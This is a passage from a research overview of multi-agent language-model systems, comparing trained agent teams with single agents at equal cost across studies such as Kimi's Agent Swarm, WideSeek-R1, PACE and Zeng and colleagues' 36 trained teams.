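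The Kimi Team also chose training tasks that are hard to finish within a step limit if the work is done in sequence, such as searching many sources or reading many documents. The training prompts don't tell the lead agent to work in parallel. In the tests, however, the delegation tool's description includes a recommendation to launch several agents at once whenever possible, so the lead agent's behaviour there doesn't come from training alone.

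To limit running time, the Kimi Team counts critical steps. For each stage of a task, this count is the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest helper. If the lead agent takes one step and four helpers take 10 steps each, the stage has 41 steps in total but only 11 critical steps. If the helpers instead take 25, 5, 5 and 5 steps, the total is still 41, but the critical count rises to 26. Splitting the work evenly therefore lowers the count. But adding a fifth helper that takes 10 steps or fewer doesn't change the count, so two systems with equal critical steps can use very different amounts of computation.

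### Total work and elapsed time

Suppose a task has four equal subtasks. One agent writes 1,000 tokens a minute and needs 10 minutes for each subtask. A team has extra work to do. The lead agent spends 3 minutes dividing the task and 5 minutes combining the results, and each helper spends 2 minutes reading its instructions and writing a report.

| How the work proceeds | Total tokens | Elapsed time |
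|---|---|---|
| One agent, one subtask after another | 40,000 | 40 minutes |
| Four helpers in parallel | 56,000 | 20 minutes |
| Four helpers in parallel, but one takes 32 minutes | 76,000 | 40 minutes |
| Four helpers, each waiting for the previous result | 56,000 | 56 minutes |

In the second row, the team uses 40% more tokens but finishes in half the time. The time saved is useful even if the answer is no better, for example when a user is waiting or a deadline is near. The speedup comes from dividing the work and requires little conversation between agents. For a task such as looking up 100 companies, an ordinary program could split the list into four and join the results.

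Gandhi and colleagues measured both a large saving and a large loss of time. Their tests include a crafting game, in which an agent has to make intermediate items before the target item, and research questions that require a chain of web searches. The table covers only tasks that both the single agent and the team solved.

| Task | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 11 steps, 6.6 seconds | 21 steps, 8.8 seconds |
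| Crafting, hard | 252 steps, 180 seconds | 694 steps, 73 seconds |
| Web research | 5 steps, 13 seconds | 121 steps, 233 seconds |

On the hard crafting tasks, the team took almost three times as many steps but finished in less than half the time. On web research, it was about 18 times slower. In the crafting game, 83.9% of the calls to helpers ran in parallel, compared with 1.6% in web research, where each search usually depended on the previous answer.

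### What Kimi's lead agent gained

The Kimi Team used three tests to compare K2.5 as a single agent with K2.5 directing helpers, a mode it calls Agent Swarm. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch requires tables of facts about many items. The third test is Moonshot's own and is weighted towards tasks that are easy to divide.

| Test | One agent | Agent Swarm |
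|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The single agent's context limit explains most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp. The single agent automatically failed a question if its searches filled its context of 256,000 tokens. When the Kimi Team let it discard its history at a set limit and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduced the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5, based on a single run. The swarm also gained steps from its helpers, which could each take up to 100, while the lead agent could take only 15. The report gives no token totals for the two modes, so the scores don't show whether delegation was a good use of computation.

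The evidence for speed is stronger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a target accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the speedup grew as the target rose. The swarm's running time increased from about 0.6 to 1.6 units as the target went from 30% to 70%, although the Kimi Team describes it as nearly constant. The single agent's time increased from about 1.8 to more than 7 units over the same range.

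These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training the lead agent, because the results table has no score for an untrained lead agent with the same helpers. In the report's main example, K2.5 analysed 24 hours of video from a computer game by giving each of 32 files to a separate helper, and then built a web page from their reports. The lead agent's published reasoning refers to an instruction file that told it to use parallel helpers for large videos. So the example shows that the system can divide a large task among many helpers, but the idea of using parallel helpers came from the instructions.

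Moonshot has since expanded the system. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, can run 300 helpers at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls in a task. The swarm later moved to Kimi K3. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives K3's BrowseComp score as 91.2%. K3 is a much stronger model, so the higher score isn't evidence of better delegation.

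### Training the helpers too

If the helpers are trained too, their records can easily make up most of the update. Suppose the lead agent starts one helper in attempt A and nine in attempt B. This produces two records from the lead agent and ten from helpers. If every record counts equally, the lead agent's decisions make up only a sixth of the update, and attempt B counts five times as much as attempt A.

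Three systems deal with this in different ways. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one shared policy for the lead agent and helpers, and averages over the agents in each attempt, so both attempts have the same weight. Gandhi and colleagues also use a shared policy, but give equal weight to each level of delegation: the lead agent, its helpers, their helpers, and so on. The table shows how this changes the weights in the example, ignoring differences in record length.

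| Method | Lead agent, both attempts | Helper in A | Nine helpers in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record counts equally | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| *WideSeek-R1* | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| *Recursive Agent Optimization* | 50% | 5% | 45% |

*WideSeek-R1* weights the attempts equally, but the lead agent's share shrinks as it starts more helpers, from 25% of the update in attempt A to 5% in attempt B. *Recursive Agent Optimization* keeps the lead agent's share from shrinking, but attempt B's helpers still count nine times as much as attempt A's.

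In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) avoid the competition by training separate policies. Their method, M-GRPO, also fixes the number of helper records at eight per attempt. It would copy A's one record to fill all eight places and randomly drop one of B's nine. A helper's reward is based 10% on correct formatting, 40% on the team's final answer and 50% on a second model's rating of the helper's work.

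M-GRPO compares all the helper records for the same question, even though the helpers may have had different subtasks. It therefore has the problem of unequal prompts that AT-GRPO avoids. Gandhi and colleagues compare every agent's reward with the average reward of the lead agents in other attempts, which has a similar weakness. They accept this because subtasks usually differ from one attempt to the next.

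#### What WideSeek-R1 learned

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Their lead agent can only delegate, while its helpers can search and read pages. The table gives item F1 on WideSearch, which is F1 calculated over the individual facts in the benchmark's tables.

| System | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1 | 28.1 |
| Team | 31.2 | 40.0 |

Training added 8.0 points for the single agent and 8.8 for the team. The team led by 11.1 points before training and 11.9 after, so most of its advantage came from its design, in which several helpers each had a fresh context and ran their own searches. The trained single agent could take 50 turns. In the team's training setup, the lead agent could start ten helpers in each of ten turns, and each helper could take 20 turns, for up to 2,000 helper turns. The team could therefore use far more computation than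 the single agent.

Some evidence suggests that training also taught the team to coordinate. As Xu and colleagues increased the number of parallel helpers to ten, the untrained team's score eventually fell, while the trained team's continued to rise. They suggest that conflicting reports overwhelmed the untrained lead agent, but the trained helpers may also have sent better reports. Training only the lead agent raised item F1 about as much as training only the helpers, and training both gave the highest score. Part of the improvement therefore comes from individual helpers searching better.

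The benefit was much smaller on ordinary questions with short answers, where the trained team averaged 59.0% and the trained single agent 57.0%. On WideSearch, both almost never produced a completely correct table, with success rates of 0.4% for the team and 0.3% for the single agent.

#### What the other two gained

Hong and colleagues started their lead agent and helper from the same 30-billion-parameter model. In the second stage of training, training both agents earned the highest reward, followed by training only the lead agent, then training a single agent. Training both also beat training only the lead agent on three research benchmarks. These results are evidence against freezing the helper, at least in this system. They report the results as curves, without final scores. The team was trained on 64 processors and the single agent on 32.

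Gandhi and colleagues report the largest gain. They trained on crafting tasks of medium difficulty and tested on harder ones, where the team succeeded 88% of the time and the single agent 20%. Both had enough context for the whole task, but the step limit applies to each agent separately, so each new helper increases the team's total steps. Removing the equal weighting of levels lowered success on medium tasks from 89% to 75%, and giving every helper the lead agent's reward instead of its own lowered it to 79%. These two comparisons keep the team structure the same, so they are good evidence that the training method matters.

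On web research, success rose from 24% to 40%, a difference of eight questions out of 50. In a third test, the agents had to find information in transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens, and the average score rose from 0.203 to 0.320. The single agent had trained with a limit of 32,000 tokens and had learned to search for matching words instead of reading. It had room for 256,000 tokens in the test, but had never trained with enough room to read everything. The test therefore shows that delegation helps a model trained with a small context, but not whether it would beat a single agent trained with a large one.

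A lead agent also has to judge whether the reports it receives are good enough. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) extends Gandhi and colleagues' method by training the same model to write criteria for judging subtasks. The training rewards criteria whose rankings of attempts agree with verified results. Training an agent to decide when to stop is less developed, and as of May 2026 Zhang had found no method that did so explicitly.

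### Teams in real use

Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel. Anthropic has described a project in which sixteen copies of Claude jointly built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Zhang notes that the public material on both products covers how the agents work in parallel, but not whether the companies trained them to coordinate. A finished compiler is evidence that a team can complete a large project, but not that the agents needed to work together.

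The same problem arises with a much larger team. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down from a smooth start. The agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives this account of the work:

1. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
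2. Agents could message others in their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in approximately 50 hours.
4. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
5. OpenAI later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The successful group received guidance of this kind.
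6. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and check a computer-verifiable version.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. They averaged one message per 48,000 tokens or so, so they evidently did a lot of work between messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

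Working in parallel clearly saved time. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. It might have needed fewer, since the agents may have repeated one another's work, but even a hundredth of the total would have taken about five months.

It is much less clear how much the messages helped. OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison run in which the same number of agents worked without communicating, and one of the thousands of agents might have found the proof independently. The model was also considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it during the project with a version that had been trained further. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the agents to cooperate, and it has not published the messages with its account.

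The best public evidence of useful exchange is that the successful group received ideas from other groups, but OpenAI arranged that exchange, not the agents. A more informative experiment would give several groups the same model, time and number of agents, and allow messages in only half of the groups. Repeating the whole project would be very expensive, so the smaller Euler problem, with about 100 agents, would be a more practical place to start.

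## Comparisons with a single agent at equal cost

On exam questions and short programs, researchers can afford to give a single agent the same resources as a team and see which does better, but repeating a project with thousands of agents is very expensive. An equal-cost comparison needs a rule for what counts as the same resources and a single agent that makes good use of them.

### The accounting rules of PACE

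Sajjadi Mohammadabadi designed PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) as a rule for these comparisons. Researchers using it state whether their experiment controlled, roughly matched, measured but let differ, or did not report each of six resources, including thinking tokens and tool calls.

PACE then sorts comparisons by what the single agent was allowed to do.

| Category | What the team competes with |
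|---|---|
| A | One answer, written by always choosing the most probable next token |
| B | Several independent answers and a vote, with no check that costs are equal |
| C | A single agent under a stated limit that also applies to the team, such as a number of thinking tokens |
| D | A curve of single-agent scores at many budgets, read off at the team's cost |

The team and the method it is compared with don't need exactly equal budgets. If a method without communication matches the team's score on the same budget or a smaller one, that can rule out a coordination effect. But the team's win over such a method counts only if the method's budget was at least as large as the team's.

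Choi and colleagues, for example, tested debate on 14 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated for two rounds were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote on the five agents' initial answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate's 4.5-point gain over a single answer therefore combines a gain of about 7.6 points from extra samples with a loss of about 3.1 points from talking. The vote uses only part of the debate run, so it can't have taken more compute. Since some other method without communication might beat the vote, the true coordination effect is −3.1 points or worse.

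### How many samples a debate costs

Five agents that debate cost far more than five samples, so a vote among five is a lenient comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as one debate:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes; the rest is the prompt. The formula assumes that each agent reads its partners' latest messages from the second round on.

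With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the agents make 3 × 2 = 6 calls, which cost as much as six samples. In the second round, each agent also reads two messages at half the cost of a sample each, which adds the cost of three more samples. The fair single-agent comparison is therefore a vote among nine samples. With five agents and three rounds, it is a vote among 35, or among 52 or 53 if every agent rereads all the messages from every earlier round, including its own.

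The formula counts tokens read and tokens written alike. A budget in money would usually allow fewer samples, because providers charge less for reading.

### Nine studies, reread

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to the published tables of nine studies, which cover 516 team configurations. In the five studies that report both a single answer and a vote, teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer were larger than chance would easily explain.

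Teams also did worse on average, scoring 3.2 points below a single answer, 5.1 points below sampled answers, and 1.2 points below single agents under a shared limit. In 356 of the 516 configurations (69%), at least one single-agent method matched or beat the team while using no more of a known resource or working under the same limit. In 51 (10%), the team was ahead under an equal limit or while using less. The other 109 are undetermined, mostly because the team beat only single-agent methods that had used less.

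In eight of the nine studies, teams scored lower on average than a single agent that could sample or had a matched budget. In the ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues, teams led by 2.0 points on average. The best result there was for a mixture of agents, in which several copies of a model answer and further calls combine the answers. It beat a vote among ten samples by 2.7 points at comparable cost, but that comparison comes from published curves of score against cost, not from a question-by-question match.

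The collection leans toward sceptics because six of the nine studies set out to audit team methods, so the averages don't estimate how often teams help in general. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and some of its results seem to come from broken set-ups. One framework running on a small Llama model scored between 5% and 25% on tests where the same model alone scored between 40% and 86%. Dropping that pairing of framework and model moves the average against sampled or matched opponents from −4.2 points to −3.6. The collection also has few long tasks with tools, where dividing the work can help more.

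The size of the token budget can also determine whether a team or a single agent scores higher. Tran and Kiela fixed the number of thinking tokens and found that debate beat a single agent by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, but trailed it by 1.2 at 500 and by 2.3 to 3.5 between 1,000 and 10,000. At 100 tokens, both the single agent and the team ran out in the middle of their reasoning, so debate's lead there is weak evidence that it works better.

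### Debate against a vote on the same questions

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a direct test in which five copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 debated for three rounds. The 250 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and every agent saw the whole question.

| Method | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
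| Vote among 16 answers | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Mixture of agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

Debate scored almost 16 points higher than a single answer, but the vote scored higher still and used fewer tokens. The single answer is also an unusually weak baseline here, because 16% of those answers had no readable final choice and counted as wrong, compared with about 4% of the responses in the debate.

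Debate scored 1.5 points below the vote before rounding, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so debate could still have a small advantage. The mixture of agents was clearly worse than a vote of equal cost. Stopping the debate after the first answers and voting on them would have saved 78% of the tokens and lowered the score by an estimated 0.8 points, which is well within the noise.

Debate also made agreement a worse sign of a right answer. The debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who relies on consensus for confidence would do better with agents that haven't spoken to each other. These results come from one small, dated model and may not hold for stronger ones.

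### When the single agent is already good

Tasks that need tools and many steps could suit teams better than exam questions do. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five designs: a single agent and four kinds of team. They kept the task prompts, tools and computing budgets the same and varied only the design and the model. The study covers 260 configurations across six benchmarks and three model families.

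The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well the single agent did. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the benefit disappears once the single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, and beyond that point extra agents tend to lower the score. Kim and colleagues checked this threshold on SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), where it correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of the configurations.

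The results also depended on the kind of task. Teams did better than a single agent on financial reasoning, which divides into parts, and worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the overhead of coordinating and to errors that spread from one agent to the next.

There are reasons to doubt that the threshold is exactly 45%. An agent that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points from a team but can lose 90, so average gains will shrink at high scores whatever the cause. High-scoring and low-scoring tasks also tend to come from different benchmarks. In the results for the two software benchmarks, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reread, one type of team gained an average of 5.6 points below the threshold and lost 13.9 above it. But each score is based on only 20 tasks, so a single task changes it by five points. When he combined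 these results with three other studies, he found no sign of a break at 45%. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

### Better prompts for a team or for one agent

A program can also improve a team without changing its weights, by searching for better role prompts. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called MA-EVOLVE in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They gave a team of planner, executor and critic the same number of model calls to search for prompts as they gave a single executor. All the roles ran on one 7-billion-parameter model with fixed weights.

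On 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, the single agent's success rate rose from about 66% to 75.4%, and the team reached 76.9%. This is no real difference, since the team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed and failed seven that the single agent solved. The team also made 32.2 calls per task, compared with 18.0 for the single agent. On WebShop, a simulated online store where scores run from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. Those two agents kept sending default messages, but Dylan and colleagues attribute all of the improvement to the executor.

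With so few tasks, the experiment can't rule out a benefit of several points. The budgets were equal only during the search. During the test, the team had nearly twice as many calls and still gained almost nothing from them.

### Thirty-six trained teams

Many of the training studies compared a trained team with a single agent that had fewer turns or lacked the team's tools. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, ran a much more thorough comparison. They trained teams in three workflows, none of which has tools:

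- **Generator and evaluator.** The generator answers, and the evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with a critique. On maths problems the generator gets up to three turns.
- **Voting.** Three voters answer separately, and an aggregator reads their answers and gives the final one.
- **Orchestrator and workers.** An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a full solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

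Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train each workflow on maths and on programming, with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and with either a shared policy or separate policies. This made 36 teams. Every agent got the same reward, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise.

They also trained a single agent for each task and model size, with the same method and limit on training steps. They tested it alone, giving one response, and with copies of it in every role of each workflow. If the copies do as well as the trained team, training the agents together added nothing over training one agent alone.

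On maths, one response from the trained single agent was right 31.4%, 49.9% and 66.6% of the time at the three sizes. The table shows the workflows' results in percent.

| Workflow | Size | Untrained team | Trained, shared policy | Trained, separate policies | Trained single agent in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 0.6B | 11.3 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| | 1.7B | 28.7 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
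| | 4B | 48.2 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Voting | 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| | 1.7B | 31.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| | 4B | 53.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 0.6B | 13.0 | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| | 1.7B | 32.1 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| | 4B | 54.8 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

Training improved the teams in all three workflows, often by a large amount, but those gains alone don't show that the teams learned to collaborate. The orchestrated teams beat one response from the trained single agent at every size, but they lost by up to 8.2 points to the same agent placed in their own workflow. The voting teams also lost to the single agent, apart from a virtual tie at 1.7 billion parameters.

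Only the generator and evaluator with separate policies clearly outperformed the single agent. On maths, they beat the single agent in the same workflow by 3.3 to 9.2 points across all three model sizes. On programming, they beat it by 4.0 and 3.1 points at the two smaller sizes, but with the largest model they solved 30.3% of the problems and the single agent solved 39.3%. The separate-policy team's training run ended early in that last case. The shared-policy team was doing about equally well at the same point in training, and it reached 38.1% after training longer.

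### Why voting and orchestration added so little

Zeng and colleagues split a team's score into how often the agents that write solutions are right by themselves and what the rest of the workflow adds. In every maths team, these agents ended up worse at the problems than the single agent trained alone.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter orchestrated team with separate policies, for example, the workers were right 37% of the time near the team's best point, while the single agent had reached 50% after the same number of steps. The synthesizer raised the team's accuracy to 56%. The team beat a lone response because the workflow made up for the weak workers and added a few points. Copies of the single agent in these roles are more skilled than the team's workers, and they benefit from the workflow too.

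The workers are weak partly because of how credit is assigned. A worker whose solution is wrong, or is cut off at the length limit, still earns the full reward if the synthesizer gets the answer right. Averaged over the maths checkpoints, 26% of the workers' cut-off solutions earned a reward, compared with 0.3% of the single agent's. Zeng and colleagues tried rewarding each voter for its own answer instead. This raised the best score of the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team from 50.9% to 56.0%, but after that peak the voters still fell behind the single agent.

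The aggregator, for its part, learned to do what a few lines of code can do. In the same voting team, it sided with a two-to-one majority in 177 of 199 cases. When one voter was right and the other two shared a wrong answer, it picked the right one in only 4 of 21 cases. Zeng and colleagues also took three answers from the trained single agent and let an ordinary program count the votes:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
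|---|---|---|---|
| Trained voting team, separate policies | 28.5% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Three answers from the single agent, counted by a program | 36.9% | 57.8% | 74.0% |

The program's vote scored 6 to 8 points higher than the trained team at every size. It generated about as many tokens as the team at the larger sizes and fewer at the smallest, so this is one of the study's cleanest comparisons at equal compute.

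The poor results for voting may be due as much to a fault in the training as to voting itself. With separate policies, the three voters share one set of weights, and the training program updated those weights three times for each update of the aggregator's. The voters grew erratic, and the team's score fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300. When Zeng and colleagues merged the three updates into one, the team kept improving and reached 60.9% at step 470. That is above the single agent's 57.8% in the table, but that agent had trained for only 290 steps. Since the single agent also improved with more training, nobody yet knows which would score higher after equally long runs.

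### What the generator and evaluator learned

Zeng and colleagues limited each maths response to 5,120 tokens. The trained single agent hit this limit in about a quarter of its attempts, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. In the team, the evaluator learned to send unfinished answers back, and the generator learned to use the extra turns.

After training with the 4-billion-parameter model, the generator left 60% of its first attempts unfinished, but 98% of those it finished were correct. Later turns turned 503 of the 838 unfinished attempts into correct answers and made only two correct answers wrong, raising the team's accuracy from 40% after one turn to 75% at the end. Before training, only 4% of first attempts were unfinished, and later turns raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

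This is a joint strategy, since stopping halfway works for the generator only if the evaluator reliably sends the work back. It also has little to do with criticism, which one would expect to be an evaluator's job. To find out how much each part contributed, Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that prompts the generator to continue whenever the length limit has cut it off. They applied the same rule to the trained single agent, and also let that agent write one longer response. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with thousands of generated tokens per problem in brackets.

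| System | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator and evaluator | 39.5 (14.1) | 57.6 (7.5) | 75.2 (7.6) |
| Same generator, fixed retry rule, no evaluator | 34.3 (11.2) | 60.4 (6.7) | 74.9 (7.1) |
| Single agent, one response | 31.4 (3.5) | 49.9 (3.3) | 66.6 (2.9) |
| Single agent, fixed retry rule | 33.3 (4.0) | 55.9 (4.1) | 73.3 (3.4) |
| Single agent, one response of up to 10,240 tokens | 33.8 (3.9) | 57.4 (4.0) | 74.6 (3.5) |
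| Single agent, one response of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6 (3.9) | 56.4 (4.1) | 76.3 (3.6) |

The team does not need the evaluator at the two larger sizes, where the fixed rule does about as well at 4 billion parameters and slightly better, within the noise, at 1.7 billion. Most of the team's lead over a single response also disappears when the single agent is allowed to continue or write a longer response. At 4 billion parameters, one long response from the single agent beat the team while using less than half as many generated tokens. Under the criterion in PACE, this rules out a coordination effect for this team, at least when the budget is measured in generated tokens.

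These controls also explain why the single agent did so badly in the generator-and-evaluator workflow. The copy that played the evaluator had never learned when to ask for another turn. At 1.7 billion parameters, the single agent scored 48.4% in this workflow, less than the 49.9% it got from one response, but it scored 55.9% when the fixed rule replaced the evaluator. It was therefore a weaker baseline for the trained team in this workflow than it seemed.

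At 1.7 billion parameters, team training did make the generator better at working over several turns, even without its partner. Under the same fixed rule, the team-trained generator beat the single agent by 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 6.8. It also beat the vote among three single-agent answers, which generated more tokens. But by PACE's definition, this generator is itself a single agent, because it continues its own work under a fixed rule and no call reads anything from another thread.

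The evidence for real collaboration is strongest with the smallest model, where the team scored 5.2 points higher with the evaluator than with the fixed rule and beat every single-agent method that Zeng and colleagues tried. The team's advantage may come from having a second solver, because in 344 of the 408 problems that it corrected in later turns, the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did. The team also generated more tokens, at 14,100 per problem compared with 10,500 for the next-best method, a vote among three answers, which scored 2.6 points lower. A vote among four would have used about as many tokens as the team, but Zeng and colleagues don't report one, so it remains unclear whether coordination explains the team's advantage.

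All of these results come from small models on problems with a single checkable answer. Zeng and colleagues trained each team only once, and they chose each team's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report results. Their version of GRPO also compares a generator's responses from different turns, which AT-GRPO was designed to avoid, so a better training method might improve this workflow's results.

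### The hidden weighting in a shared policy

The generator and evaluator did much worse on maths when they shared a policy than when they had separate ones, partly because of a setting that nobody chose.

When several roles train one set of weights, their updates add up. The training program averages each response's learning signal over its tokens. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team, the aggregator's responses averaged 163 tokens and the voters' 2,241, so each aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as a voter token. The many small adjustments from a long solution probably also partly cancel each other, unlike those from a short verdict.

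The aggregator writes one of the team's four responses, so an equal division would give it 25% of the gradient, the combined adjustment to the weights. Zeng and colleagues measured its share at between 76% and 90%. In the shared-policy generator-and-evaluator team of the same size, the evaluator's share was 79% to 95%, compared with 50% under an equal division. The shared model was therefore mostly learning to pick an answer and only slowly learning to solve the problems. In the programming version of the voting team, where the two roles write responses of similar length, the aggregator's share stayed between 15% and 33%.

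Zeng and colleagues then weighted each role's learning signal by the average length of its responses. The voting team made most of its progress in 136 training steps, compared with 281 without the weighting. Its best score was 49.2%, close to the 50.9% of the team with separate policies, but it too then declined, losing 14.5 points by the end of the run. Slower learning had apparently protected the unweighted team's shared policy from the decline that affects faster-learning ones.

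A single agent's training update doesn't have to be divided between roles. Any comparison between shared and separate policies can measure the effect of response lengths rather than of sharing, unless the researcher checks how much of the update each role receives.

### Is any budget fair?

A defender of teams could reply that the choice of which resource to hold equal determines the outcome. Equal tokens favour a single agent, because a team has to use some of its tokens to read messages, while equal time favours a team whose members work in parallel. If the budgets are equal in money, the result depends on current prices.

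Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replies that PACE doesn't treat tokens as the only budget. Under PACE, researchers report the gap on every resource they measured and leave the others blank instead of guessing. Some conclusions also hold whichever resource is used as the budget. In Choi and colleagues' debates, the vote used no more time or any other resource than the debate and still scored higher. Speed is also a weak argument for the generator and evaluator, because they take turns instead of working in parallel.

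The reply is weaker when a team uses less of one resource but more of another. If a team answers in half the time with twice the tokens, PACE records both differences but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. Whether the team is better then depends on how much the user minds waiting. This trade-off is common in large systems such as Kimi's Agent Swarm, and the nine studies can't be used to assess it because none of them controlled elapsed time.

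Any of these budgets can easily omit the cost of designing the team. In a simulation, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the best of 20 team designs on 100 practice questions, although none was truly better than a single agent. A naive test showed a gain for the chosen design in 24.6% of the runs, and a test that kept the choice of design separate from the final questions cut this to 2.0%. The search also raised the total cost to almost six times that of the final test.

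Teams also use computing during training. Zeng and colleagues gave the teams and the single agents the same nominal number of training steps, but in each attempt at a problem a voting team writes four responses and a single agent writes one. The voting teams therefore lost even though they had more computing to learn from. The same imbalance makes the generator and evaluator team's lead look bigger than it is. At 1.7 billion parameters, that team scored 7.6 points higher than one response from the single agent, with both at their best within 300 steps. When the single agent trained for 390 steps, it gained another four points, more than half of that lead.

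## Tests that swap roles or tamper with messages

An equal-cost comparison scores the team as a whole, so it can't show which part produced a higher score. An intervention changes one part, keeps the rest fixed and measures how the result changes. For example, Zeng and colleagues replaced a trained evaluator with a fixed retry rule, and Zhang and colleagues hid one step of a conversation to measure its influence. Other experiments swap the agents' roles or change the messages between them.

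### Training apart and trading places

Zhao and colleagues ran two interventions on their Plan-Path team, in which a programmer writes code to find a route and a planner decides on the moves. They used the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Set-up | Routes solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained single agent | 5% |
| Each role trained and tested alone | 11% and 14.5% |
| The two separately trained agents, combined in a team | 16% |
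| Two agents trained together | 96% |
| The same two agents with their roles exchanged | 6% |

The gap between 16% and 96% is good evidence that the agents have to practise in the team's workflow. It is weaker evidence that they have to adapt to each other, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret it. A planner trained alone has not practised reading a partner's program and its output. It might have learned to do so just as well with a frozen partner, whose weights never change. Training one agent at a time with a frozen partner would distinguish between the two explanations.

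When the two models swapped roles, so that the one trained as the programmer received the planner's prompts and vice versa, the team scored below the untrained team's 10%. Training had therefore made the models different, and neither could do the other's job.

The drop shows that the agents have specialized, but not that they read each other's work. Agents trained separately for each role would also do worse if they were swapped. In this team, the output formats alone could cause much of the drop. The programmer has to write a block of Python that prints a route, while the planner has to write the route itself after a special marker. If a model has learned only to write routes, it gives the environment no program to run when it is put in the programmer's role.

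A team can also collaborate without performing worse after a role swap. In the shared-policy version, both roles run on the same weights, so swapping them changes nothing. That version also solved 96% of the routes.

The trained planner probably doesn't solve the grids by itself, since neither role got past 14.5% when trained alone. But the planner's prompt contains the whole task, so the direct test would keep the planner in its own role and change only what it reads from the programmer.

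### Messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication, and one can be met without the other. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what the receiving agent does.

In one experiment, pairs of small neural networks trained on simple games in which the payoffs depended on both agents' actions. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, each agent sent the other a symbol. After training, an agent's symbol carried information about its next action, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans.

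Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs while a program replaced every symbol with a random one before delivery. Agents could learn nothing from their partners' symbols, but the symbols they sent still carried almost as much information about their own actions. In the smallest games, the measure was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 with real ones. This happened because each agent's network used the same internal layers to choose its symbol and its action. When separate networks made the two choices, the measure fell to 0.028.

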